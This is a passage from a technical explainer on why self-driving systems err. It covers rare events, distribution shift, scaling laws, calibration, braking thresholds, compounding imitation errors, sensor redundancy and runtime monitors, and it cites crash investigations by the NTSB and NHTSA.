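The better-known "curse of dimensionality" is a different problem, which comes from the number of variables. To map an unknown function on a grid with 10 steps per variable, you need 100 measurements for two variables and 10 billion for ten. A camera image has tens of thousands of variables, but deep learning can handle images by compressing them into far fewer useful features. Go also has an enormous number of positions, but every game ends in a win or a loss, which gives a learner some feedback.

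Rare events can be hard to learn even when there is only one variable. For example, learning how often a coin lands on its edge may take millions of tosses. Driving involves rare events and is also high-dimensional. Liu and Feng note that most research on unbalanced image collections deals with ratios of common to rare examples of about 100 to 1, while the ratio for safety-critical driving can be about a million to 1.

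A rate this low is also easy to get wrong. If cars in the next lane swerve without warning once in a million encounters, a network that estimates the chance at one in 10,000 is off by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But its estimate is a hundred times too high, and the car may brake unnecessarily. An estimate of zero is even closer in percentage points, but it leaves the car unprepared for a swerve.

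The natural fix is to train mostly on critical examples, but someone has to identify them first. Liu and Feng warn that a collection of crashes isn't enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. Parts of a crash recording, such as the uneventful minute before another driver swerved, may contain nothing useful.

Liu and Feng wrote that self-driving cars were still much less safe than human drivers, mainly because safety-critical events are rare. The record since then shows that developers could get past that level of safety. Rarity made learning harder but did not prevent it, at least for the kinds of crash that are common enough to count.

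### When the road changes

Engineers usually split one set of recordings into training data and test data. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) point out in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* that this makes the two alike but does not ensure that either resembles what the car will meet in use. A difference between the recordings and the conditions in use is called distribution shift, and it tends to grow after release as the world changes.

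Suppose a network is wrong on 0.1% of frames in clear weather and 5% of frames in snow, and snow makes up 1% of the test data (all figures are invented). Its measured error rate is about 0.15%. In a winter week when 30% of the driving is in snow, the same network's error rate rises to about 1.6%, roughly ten times the measured rate.

In that example only the mix of inputs has changed. A harder kind of shift changes the correct behaviour. If a city turns a bus lane into a general lane, cars can now drive in it, even though the street may look much the same. Old data then does harm, because every earlier recording of that street trains the system to stay out of the lane.

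Shift can also start inside the vehicle. When Waymo's cars began passing school buses, an existing rule was receiving predictions that its designers had not planned for, although the buses were the same as before.

More data removes this kind of error only if the data comes from the new conditions. A developer expanding from Phoenix to Boston learns more about snow from one Boston winter than from ten more years in Phoenix. For this reason, Xu and colleagues included some cities only in their test data, so that a model can't score well just because it was trained on the same streets.

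### Requirements nobody wrote down

For ordinary software, engineers write down what the program must do and then check that it does so. Kuwajima and colleagues argue that learned models lack such a specification, and they propose treating the test data as one. In their example, they divide driving conditions by weather (fine or rainy) and time (day or night), give each combination a share of the test data, and set a separate accuracy requirement for each. The error that matters most might vary with the conditions, from mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle on a city street by day to missing a vehicle on a highway at night.

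Without such choices, the training target becomes the specification by default. Many driving models learn to copy human drivers, including those who roll through stop signs, even though nobody decided that the car should do this. Training on more recordings of the same drivers would make the car do it more consistently.

People who write the requirements down have to make debatable choices. In the Waymo collection, raters start each proposed path at 10 points and deduct 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. So two inefficiencies lower the score as much as one safety problem, although raters can deduct more when a path has several faults. Xu and colleagues criticise older scoring methods for heavily penalising leaving the road, which may be the safest choice in an emergency.

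The choice of score can change which system looks best. In one comparison, a model had one of the smallest average distances from the path the car actually took, but raters gave it worse scores than most of the other models.

Errors of this kind can be easy to fix once someone notices them. Waymo's first school bus correction required a person to set a single priority.

### Is a flawless system impossible?

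Whether a driving system can be flawless depends on what flawless means. A car that moves at a useful speed near people can't always stop in time to avoid hitting someone, and the Bayes error makes some wrong predictions unavoidable. But nothing above shows that a system couldn't avoid every mistake that an ideal driver with the same sensors would have avoided, such as driving past a stopped school bus. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance of meeting something new, and a system may well handle new things correctly. The curse of rarity makes learning harder, but it doesn't prove that such a system is impossible.

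People sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorems as proof that training data cannot remove every error. David Wolpert proved the best-known ones in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. To see the idea, suppose two situations are missing from a learner's training data, and the right action in each is either "brake" or "go". There are four possible combinations of right answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last. Its average score across the four combinations is 50%, the same as a coin toss's, and so is every other learner's.

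The theorem shows that no method can generalise from data without some assumption about how new situations resemble old ones, but not that a driving system must make errors on real roads. The average gives equal weight to every imaginable world, including one where cars should brake for cyclists in red jackets and speed up for cyclists in blue ones. In the real world, similar scenes mostly call for similar actions, and learners rely on that. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out reliable driving software, just as it doesn't rule out people learning to drive.

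Experience cannot prove that no avoidable errors remain. When driving situations have a heavy-tailed distribution, a log of any finite length leaves some chance of a new situation, which might be the first that the system gets wrong.

### How far scale pushes errors down

Developers can reply that errors keep falling as models and datasets grow, whatever the theoretical limits. The largest published test of this for driving is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Waymo trained 84 models to predict where road users would go, drawing on 447,000 hours of human driving. The models received positions, speeds, road lines and traffic lights that a perception system had already extracted, rather than camera images.

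As the amount of computation C grew, the models' prediction loss L (a measure that is low when a model gives high probability to what really happened) fell along a curve:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving the constant L∞ as a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues found that the curve fits the data much better with this floor than without it.

The models also drove in simulation for 30 seconds at a time, and the larger ones failed less often. A drive counted as a failure if the car hit something or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. By that definition, a car that illegally passed a school bus would fail only if it got well ahead of the human or hit something.

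Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect that the floor comes from limited data, overlapping training examples, the simplified inputs and other ordinary causes, though they also consider irreducible uncertainty, as with the pedestrians at the curb. A floor in a fitted curve applies to one family of models with one set of inputs, so a different design may get below it.

In NVIDIA's study *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to plan a path directly from camera images, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error in the car's predicted position three seconds ahead from 93.6 to 91.2 centimeters. From the fitted curve, they estimate that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. If we extend the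 same curve to unlimited data, the total improvement with this design is only about 7%.

But a larger network reached the smaller one's best error with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. The smaller network had apparently been too small to use all the information in the recordings. It also had a single front camera and no memory of earlier frames, so much of its uncertainty came from information its designers had left out.

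Better predictions didn't reliably produce better driving. In a simulator, on two highway routes with little traffic, Naumann and colleagues' cars left the road about once per kilometer, and that rate stopped improving after 256 hours of training data. They attribute this partly to distribution shift, since a car that drifts slightly reaches positions missing from the recorded human driving (see the next section). *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found a power law for prediction errors but not for driving.

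Later results are more encouraging. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that success in simulated driving rose with every doubling of the data, though more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. Success showed no sign of a plateau for a diffusion planner, which can generate several different paths. A planner trained to output one average path can choose a bad one when the examples disagree, because the average of swerving left and swerving right is driving straight ahead.

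Choosing training data well can matter more than adding more of it. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divides the available recordings into groups, estimates how much the driving score would improve with more data from each group, and repeatedly adds data from the group with the largest estimated improvement. This method beat other ways of choosing data while using up to 80% less data. It addresses the curse of rarity directly, but it can only choose among recordings that exist.

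Simulation can supply some of the rest. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a system that turns ordinary single-camera videos into the multi-camera views a driving model needs, so that a clip of a strange accident can become training material. The synthetic scenes made driving models more robust to rare events, but the benefit depended on how closely the videos matched the situations the model was meant to handle. World models, networks that predict how a whole scene will develop, could in principle generate rare events without such a clip. But they also learn from recordings, and Sarkar and Czarnecki warn that driving data often contain only typical behaviour. If none of the recordings show a mattress falling off a truck, a world model trained on them may not generate that event.

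A driving system that has never seen a mattress fall off a truck might still manage if it has seen mattresses and seen other things fall off trucks. The 2024 study of imitation learning found that models trained on more data could handle some new scenarios by combining familiar elements. This is the best counterargument to the Good–Turing calculation, because a situation can be new as a whole but familiar in all its parts. How far this ability extends is an open question.

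Tests on rare situations suggest that research models still need much improvement. Xu and colleagues describe six models with average scores between 7.5 and 8.0 out of 10 on Waymo's collection. Such averages can hide serious errors, because a path far from anything the raters considered still gets 4 points. A model could average 8 by driving perfectly in two thirds of the scenarios and going badly wrong in the rest.

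The newest idea is to have the model reason in words before it acts. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a collection drawn from 1,000 recorded scenarios, including accidents, construction zones and bad weather. The best reasoning models did better than models that don't reason; the top one averaged 5.1, compared with 3.5 for the best non-reasoning model. But most averages were between 3 and 5, scores given for ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. These were research and general-purpose models that hadn't been trained on this collection, so their scores are weak evidence of how a commercial robotaxi would perform.

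More surprisingly, the path a model planned often didn't match the action it had just written. The two disagreed in 50% to 97% of the scenarios, depending on the model. For example, a model might write that its lane was closed ahead and that it would slow down and steer left, then plan a path straight ahead at the same speed. When the two disagreed, the written action was usually better. In those cases, the model's reasoning had reached the right response to a rare event, and the error arose in turning that reasoning into a path.

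## How a small error becomes a wrong manoeuvre

Several times a second, a driving system reduces a huge number of sensor measurements to a few choices, such as whether to brake. A slight change in the image can make the system label an object differently, and the new label can trigger hard braking. The braking puts the car in a new position, where its next decision may be harder.

### Small changes and flipped labels

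A neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and repeats this over many layers. One layer is enough to show how a tiny change can matter. Suppose a detector's score s for "pedestrian" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, and the detector converts the score to a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 3 gives a probability of 95%. If every pixel gets brighter or darker at random by one level out of 256, the changes mostly cancel and the score moves by about 0.1. But if each pixel moves by one level in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 10, to −7, and the probability drops to 0.1%, though a person would see no difference in the image.

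Random camera noise is therefore mostly harmless, but a change designed for a particular network can cause a serious error. Low sun or a dirty lens isn't designed to mislead the network, but it alters many pixels together, and some of those changes may push the score in the same direction.

A label can also change when the scores have barely changed, because it depends only on which score is highest. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never predicted her path correctly.

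Whatever the cause, the label changes matter because the prediction module predicts different motion for a vehicle than for a person on foot. The car was travelling at about 45 mph when it detected her, roughly 350 feet away. By the stopping formula in the previous section, it needed about 130 feet to stop. It could have stopped without identifying her, as long as it predicted that something would cross its lane.

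### Confident and wrong

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the objects it labels "pedestrian" with 95% confidence, about 95% should be pedestrians.

Networks tend to be overconfident, partly because of how engineers train them. The usual training score keeps improving as the network raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 95% towards 100%. A large network that already gets its training examples right therefore keeps becoming more confident, but its accuracy on new examples doesn't rise to match. A fixed list of labels also causes overconfidence, because a classifier whose only labels are "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian" has to divide 100% among them even when the camera shows a loose horse.

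To measure calibration, engineers sort predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 10,000 detections:

| Confidence group | Detections | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 1,000 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 2,000 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 7,000 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |

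The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections n in each group out of a total of N:

ECE = sum over groups of (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

That gives 4.6 points here. The top group has the smallest gap, but its detections are wrong 5% of the time instead of the stated 2%, so a planner using the stated figure would allow for less than half the errors that occur.

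*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested networks that detect objects in three dimensions on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The networks were overconfident, and a correction applied after training reduced the problem. The simplest corrections make each confidence score more realistic, for example by lowering 98% to 95%, but they keep the scores in the same order. If a network gave a pedestrian a lower score than a plastic bag, the pedestrian's score will still be lower after the correction.

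Recalibration can also correct a network's confidence without improving its perception. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study of detectors on foggy street scenes in which recalibration made the confidence more accurate, but fog still made the detectors worse at locating objects. Calibration is also measured as an average, so a network that is overconfident at night and underconfident by day can have an ECE near zero when day and night data are measured together.

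### Right for the wrong reason

Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the right answer, even if the pattern has nothing to do with why the answer is right. Researchers call reliance on such patterns shortcut learning. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple network that Li and colleagues trained to plan a path using only the car's own speed and acceleration. The network had no camera and no information about the road or other traffic, yet its paths were as close to those of human drivers in the nuScenes dataset as the best systems' paths were.

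This shortcut works because cars mostly keep doing what they are doing. A car travelling at a steady 30 mph will probably be about 130 feet further along in three seconds, and a car that is braking for a red light will probably keep braking. The shortcut fails when the car has to do something different, such as brake for a child, which is when a mistake does the most harm.

Harder test data can expose a shortcut. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five models on recordings with more varied driving than nuScenes. AD-MLP, another simple network of this kind, had the largest position errors and also drove worst in simulation.

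### When to brake

Even when the probability of an obstacle is well calibrated, designers must choose how high it has to be before the car brakes. With a lower threshold, the car misses fewer obstacles but brakes more often for shadows and steam. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles, about a year at the 2 million miles a week used earlier, and meets 10,000 obstacles that require hard braking and 10 million harmless things that look a little like obstacles. All the numbers in the table are invented.

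| Brake if probability exceeds | Obstacles missed | Needless hard braking | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10 (0.1%) | 10,000 (0.1%) | 42 |
| 2% | 50 (0.5%) | 1,000 (0.01%) | 14 |
| 20% | 200 (2%) | 100 (0.001%) | 40 |

The injury column is based on assumed rates of one injury per 5 missed obstacles and one per 250 needless hard brakings, the latter taken from the phantom-braking example in the first section. Nearly all the injuries come from needless braking at the lowest threshold and from missed obstacles at the highest.

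The best threshold follows from the two risks. If m is the chance that a missed obstacle injures someone and f is the chance that a needless braking does, the car should brake when the probability p of an obstacle satisfies:

p > f / (f + m)

With f = 0.004 and m = 0.2, that is about 2%. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, and a threshold chosen in clear weather may be wrong in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that two recent detector studies set their thresholds on data like the training data and kept the same thresholds when conditions changed, so neither can guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. In one of these studies, most of a detector's errors on an unfamiliar set of recordings were missed objects.

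NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes a four-year investigation, which ended in June 2026, of false braking by Tesla's driver-assistance features on open highways. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, and NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on a sunny road with shadows across it, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

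NHTSA found no collisions. At the invented rate of one injury per 250 needless brakings, these slowdowns would have caused about 100 injuries. But they were often milder than hard braking, and a driver could cut them short. If needless braking were a hundred times less dangerous than in the table, the best threshold would fall from 2% to about 0.02%, though passengers might not tolerate so much needless braking. Tesla changed its software in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case without requiring any action, but said this did not mean it had found that no defect existed.

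False braking by a driverless system has hurt people. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that hard braking by Zoox's system contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. In one case, according to Zoox, a motorcyclist came up fast behind the car and moved across the lane from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, which helped cause one. A cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk could also trigger the braking, according to NHTSA's (2025) notice of the 258-vehicle recall.

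Engineers can also reduce false braking by making the car wait for more evidence, but the car then travels further before it brakes. Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression", which delayed planned braking for one second in case the alarm was false. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that the feature delayed braking in Tempe when braking could still have made the impact less severe. At about 40 mph, a car travels nearly 60 feet in one second. The design relied on the human operator to take over, but she had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone.

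### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A car's steering and braking affect what its cameras see next, so an error can change its later inputs. Engineers call this a closed loop. A network that labels photographs has no such loop, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next. If a car drifts a foot to the left, it is in a position that good human drivers are rarely in, so the recordings of human driving it learned from may contain few examples of how to get back.

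Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a system that learns by copying. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. If a policy π copies an expert π* over T steps, their result is:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total expected cost of a drive, and ε is the chance that the policy acts differently from the expert in a situation the expert would encounter. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition that a longer drive has more steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and more steps afterwards in which it can face unfamiliar situations.

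Suppose a car makes 10 decisions a second and the chance of a mistake at each one, ε, is 1 in 100,000. Over one minute, or 600 decisions, the chance of a mistake is about 0.6%. If the car never recovers, a mistake leads to 300 bad decisions on average, so the expected number of bad decisions is about 1.8. Over ten minutes, the chance of a mistake is about 6% and a mistake leads to 3,000 bad decisions on average, so the expected number is about 180, a hundred times as many as in a one-minute drive.

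The result assumes that the penalty for each step is between 0 and 1, and that engineers measured ε only in situations the expert encountered. It describes the worst case, which some problems reach, but most driving mistakes are recoverable, since a car that drifts a foot can usually steer back.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces DAgger, a method that starts by training a policy on an expert's demonstrations. The policy then drives, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it got into. Engineers add those answers to the training data, train again and repeat. Over a drive of T decisions, this limits the added bad decisions to about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over right afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in the situations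 the policy itself gets into. At ten decisions a second, if a mistake leads to at most two seconds of bad driving, u is 20, and ten minutes of driving at the same ε adds at most about 1.2 bad decisions instead of 180.

In tests on a racing game and a Super Mario game, DAgger did better than earlier methods. But if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u is as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger also requires letting a half-trained policy make mistakes, which is a good reason to do it in a simulator.

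Later theoretical results differ on how harmful copying alone is. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the damage grows at most in proportion to the length of the drive if engineers use a training score called the logarithmic loss. The proof assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the network can represent the expert exactly, and that the network uses the same parameters at every step.

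That argument is hard to apply to steering angles, because a network that turns the wheel 2.01 degrees when the expert turned it 2.00 has technically chosen a different action, and so almost never matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that for such actions the errors of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with time, even in a system where disturbances would otherwise die out. This too is a worst case. In their experiments, errors grew much less when the policy committed to several actions at once. They also prove that copying works well if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough, which supports recording some drives in which a human deliberately starts off-centre and corrects.

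### Good predictions, bad driving

Because of this feedback, a system can do well on recordings and badly on the road. An open-loop test compares a planned path with a recording, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the car carries out its plan and must then respond to the result.

Wang and colleagues used published results for seven systems to compare the average distance between the planned path and the human one with a driving score from a simulator. UniAD had the smallest distance, 0.73 meters, but the second-worst driving score, while Hydra-NeXt had a larger distance, 0.92 meters, and the best score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller distances always went with better driving, but the figures they print give −0.14. With seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from no relationship.

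NAVSIM, a better open-loop test, checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, among other things. Its score correlated much better with the driving score, at 0.90 across eight systems. That is encouraging, but the eight systems differ in their sensors and training data, and the same system's driving score can vary by about 5 points from run to run.

NAVSIM still replays recorded traffic. If the car cuts in front of another driver, that driver carries on as recorded, whereas a real one might brake or swerve. A car that drives slightly too slowly also loses little in NAVSIM's four seconds, but over a whole route it can miss a green light and fall further behind. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that open-loop scores should only supplement closed-loop tests, because they can't measure accumulating errors or recovery. Guan and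 colleagues recommend using at least one open-loop and one closed-loop test, since closed-loop results depend on the simulator.

### Buridan's Principle

Even with perfect perception and training, a driving system would still sometimes hesitate. Leslie Lamport explains in *Buridan's Principle* (1984) that no device can always make a discrete choice within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuous quantity, such as a distance.

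Lamport's example is a driver who stops at a railroad crossing and has to decide whether to cross before a train arrives. If the driver gets there early enough, the car is on the far side when the train comes, and if the driver gets there late, it is still on the near side. Physical systems change continuously, so a tiny change in arrival time can't make the car jump from one side to the other, and some arrival times in between must leave it on the track when the train comes.

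The argument doesn't depend on how the driver decides, so it applies equally to a person, a neural network and a hand-written rule. A rule to stop if undecided doesn't help, because the driver then has to decide whether they are undecided. Random noise can end a driver's indecision, but it can just as easily cause it.

A computer program seems to escape, since it can compare two numbers in a fixed time. But a circuit first has to turn a sensor's voltage into digits, and a voltage on the border between 0 and 1 can leave the circuit undecided. In a well-designed circuit, the chance of this falls exponentially with the time t allowed:

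P(undecided after t) ≈ e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is a property of the circuit. Suppose it is one nanosecond, and a fleet makes 3.6 billion decisions a week, all of them borderline. If each decision is allowed 30 nanoseconds, the fleet would have about one failed decision every 57 years, and with 40 nanoseconds, about one every million years. A car that decides ten times a second has 100 million nanoseconds for each decision, so it can easily wait that long.

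Hesitation by the whole vehicle is a more realistic danger, because the planner decides again every tenth of a second and its decision can change. For example, suppose a car is doing 30 mph, 100 feet from a traffic light, when the light turns yellow, and the yellow lasts three seconds. The car can stop in about 65 feet or reach the line in 2.3 seconds, so either choice is fine. But if it brakes gently (at 10 feet per second squared) for a second and a half and then continues at its new speed, it reaches the line just after the light turns red.

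Engineers can make the planner stick to its first choice unless something important changes, such as a pedestrian stepping out. They can also have the car slow down before it decides. Lamport describes a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road who can't decide which way to pass it. A driver who keeps going at full speed may hit the tree, but one who slows in proportion to the danger will stop in front of it and can then take as long as necessary to choose a side. Slowing to a stop doesn't work on a railroad track, where stopping is dangerous.

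### When goals conflict

A planner usually has to balance several goals, often by giving each a penalty and choosing the plan with the lowest total. Suppose a double-parked van blocks the lane. The penalty is 1 point for each second the car has already waited, 20 points for crossing the center line, and 10 points for each percentage point of collision risk. If the estimated risk of passing is 3%, the penalty for passing is 50 points, so the car waits 50 seconds before it goes. If a perception error lowers the estimate to 0.1%, the penalty falls to 21 points and the car goes after 21 seconds, when there may not be a safe gap.

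The weights can be wrong even when perception is right, and a sensible goal can outweigh others when it shouldn't, as the goal of keeping out of a bus's way did in Waymo's school bus violations. A strict order of priorities prevents such trade-offs, but if "never cross the center line" always outranks "make progress", the car will wait behind the van until somebody moves it.

Of the eight systems compared, the research planner SafeDrive scored best for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues see a conflict between safety and progress in these results, and attribute the low rank to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they say the version of the driving score used for this comparison leaves out slow driving. Two of the systems that beat SafeDrive in closed-loop driving also made less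 progress than it did on NAVSIM.

The choice of score matters. Hydra-NeXt gets 65.9 points under rules that penalise slow driving and 73.9 under rules that drop this penalty and allow more time. Under the stricter rules, driving too slowly multiplies a route's score by 0.7, the same penalty as for running a red light. An engineer who tunes a planner to that score treats the two as equally bad.

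## What redundancy, monitoring and fallback can catch

A vehicle can be safer than its learned components if something else catches their mistakes in time. Lidar may detect a cyclist that the cameras missed, and a fixed rule can override a plan that takes the car too close to a truck. If nothing on board resolves the problem, the car can stop and request help from a person. But a backup helps much less if it tends to fail at the same time as the component it backs up.

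### Redundant channels and common causes

Suppose a car has two perception channels, one using cameras and the other lidar and radar, and each misses 1 object in 1,000 (an invented figure). The car brakes if either channel reports an obstacle, so it fails to brake only when both miss. If the misses are independent, both channels miss 1 object in a million. But suppose 5% of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as dense fog, that makes both miss the same object. Then both miss about 1 object in 20,000, roughly 50 times as many.

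Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula for two channels with the same small miss rate p:

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the channels' misses. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) shows that when errors are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that one sensor fails given that the other has failed. In the example it is 5%. If engineers cut each channel's miss rate to 1 in 10,000 but 5% of the misses still share a cause, the joint miss rate falls only by a factor of 10, compared with a factor of 100 if the misses were independent.

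Berk and colleagues use two kinds of model for larger groups of sensors. The binomial model gives every sensor the same fixed chance of error and treats the sensors as independent, like separate coins. The beta-binomial model lets the chance of error vary from one situation to the next, but all the sensors share whatever value it takes. On a clear day it might be close to zero for all of them, and in fog it might be high for all of them. The model draws this chance from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with two parameters that follow from p and ρ:

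θ₁ = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and θ₂ = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, the models give these results:

| Failure | Binomial (independent) | Beta-binomial (ρ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two sensors miss | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| At least two of three miss | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| All three miss | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 200,000 |

A majority vote among three sensors misses more objects than two sensors that can each trigger the brakes, because any two that miss an object together outvote the third. But voting reduces braking for phantom obstacles. If each sensor reports a phantom obstacle in 1 of 1,000 empty scenes, a car that brakes for either of two sensors will brake in nearly 1 in 500 of them.

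Correlation between errors matters even more when the sensors are very reliable. Berk and colleagues consider three identical sensors combined by majority vote, each with one safety-relevant error per 10 million hours. With a correlation of 0.00001, the system makes roughly one error per 300 billion hours, a rate that is still tiny but about seven million times higher than if the sensors' errors were independent.

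Independence would also greatly shorten testing. Berk and colleagues calculate that showing the three-sensor system has less than one error per 10 million hours would take 40 hours of error-free driving if the sensors were independent, and 19 million hours if they were fully dependent. But testers would also have to show that the correlation is low enough, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

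Mobileye, which develops driving systems for car makers, uses one perception subsystem with cameras and another with lidar and radar. It describes the chance of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' miss rates, which is right only if the misses are independent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) notes that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. The two may still fail in different ways, which would make joint misses rarer. In fog, for example, the camera might miss a car while the lidar reports an object that isn't there.

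Engineers can often prevent shared hardware and software faults by separating the components. Using different kinds of sensor reduces the shared causes of performance insufficiencies but can't eliminate them, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). Separate sensors also don't help if the fault lies in something they share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of software that freezes or delays sensor data before the car combines it. At 30 mph, a delay of a fifth of a second misplaces a parked car by almost nine feet.

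### How often real channels fail together

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares a camera-only detector with a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings, noting which of them found each of 187,544 objects. The miss rates below are sums of the paper's published shares, and the last column is the product of the two single-sensor rates.

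| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Adding the camera to the lidar reduced misses by about a fifth, from 39.8% to 31.2%. If the two sensors' misses had been independent, the reduction would have been nearly half. Distance explains part of the overlap, since far objects are hard for both sensors to detect, but even within each distance band they miss the same objects more often than expected from independent misses.

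These rates are much too high to describe a working robotaxi. They come from research detectors judged one frame at a time, with distant objects included, and an object counted as found only if the detector's box overlapped the true one well enough. The correlation is probably more informative than the rates. Within 10 meters it is about 0.16, and if two channels with that correlation each miss 1 object in 1,000, both will miss the same object about 1 time in 6,000. But the correlation can't be assumed to stay the same as misses become rarer. It might even rise if the remaining misses are objects that are hard for every sensor.

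Using different networks on the same kind of image helps less. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between their errors. Changing the network's design made almost no difference, while training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58. These were simple networks that got 9% to 34% of the images wrong, and some of those images may have been hard for any network.

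ISO 21448 allows developers to set easier validation targets (the pass marks of particular tests) for redundant channels. Betschinske and colleagues warn that developers must first check the channels for shared failure modes. They expect this approach to work mostly for parts of a function, because a second, fully independent channel for something as complex as emergency braking is usually too expensive.

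### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is software that checks a learned component while the car is driving and raises an alarm when the component's output may be wrong. Many monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. One simple method stores the network's internal features for every training image and raises the alarm when a new image's features are far from their fifth-nearest neighbor among the stored ones.

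Researchers often score such monitors by their false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, explains the procedure. The tester sets the threshold so that the monitor catches at least 95% of the abnormal inputs, then measures the share of normal inputs that also trigger it. That share is about 95% for a monitor that can't tell normal inputs from abnormal ones.

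Even a monitor with a score of 5% can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose a camera produces 10 images a second and 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Out of a million images, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and also flags about 50,000 familiar ones. Only about 1 alarm in 500 is real, and the car gets a false alarm about every two seconds.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. A network may detect a pedestrian in a strange costume but miss an ordinary one half hidden by a van. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch therefore trained a monitor to predict directly whether a detector has missed a person (*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, 2026). It compares the detector's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision network and raises an alarm when the two disagree.

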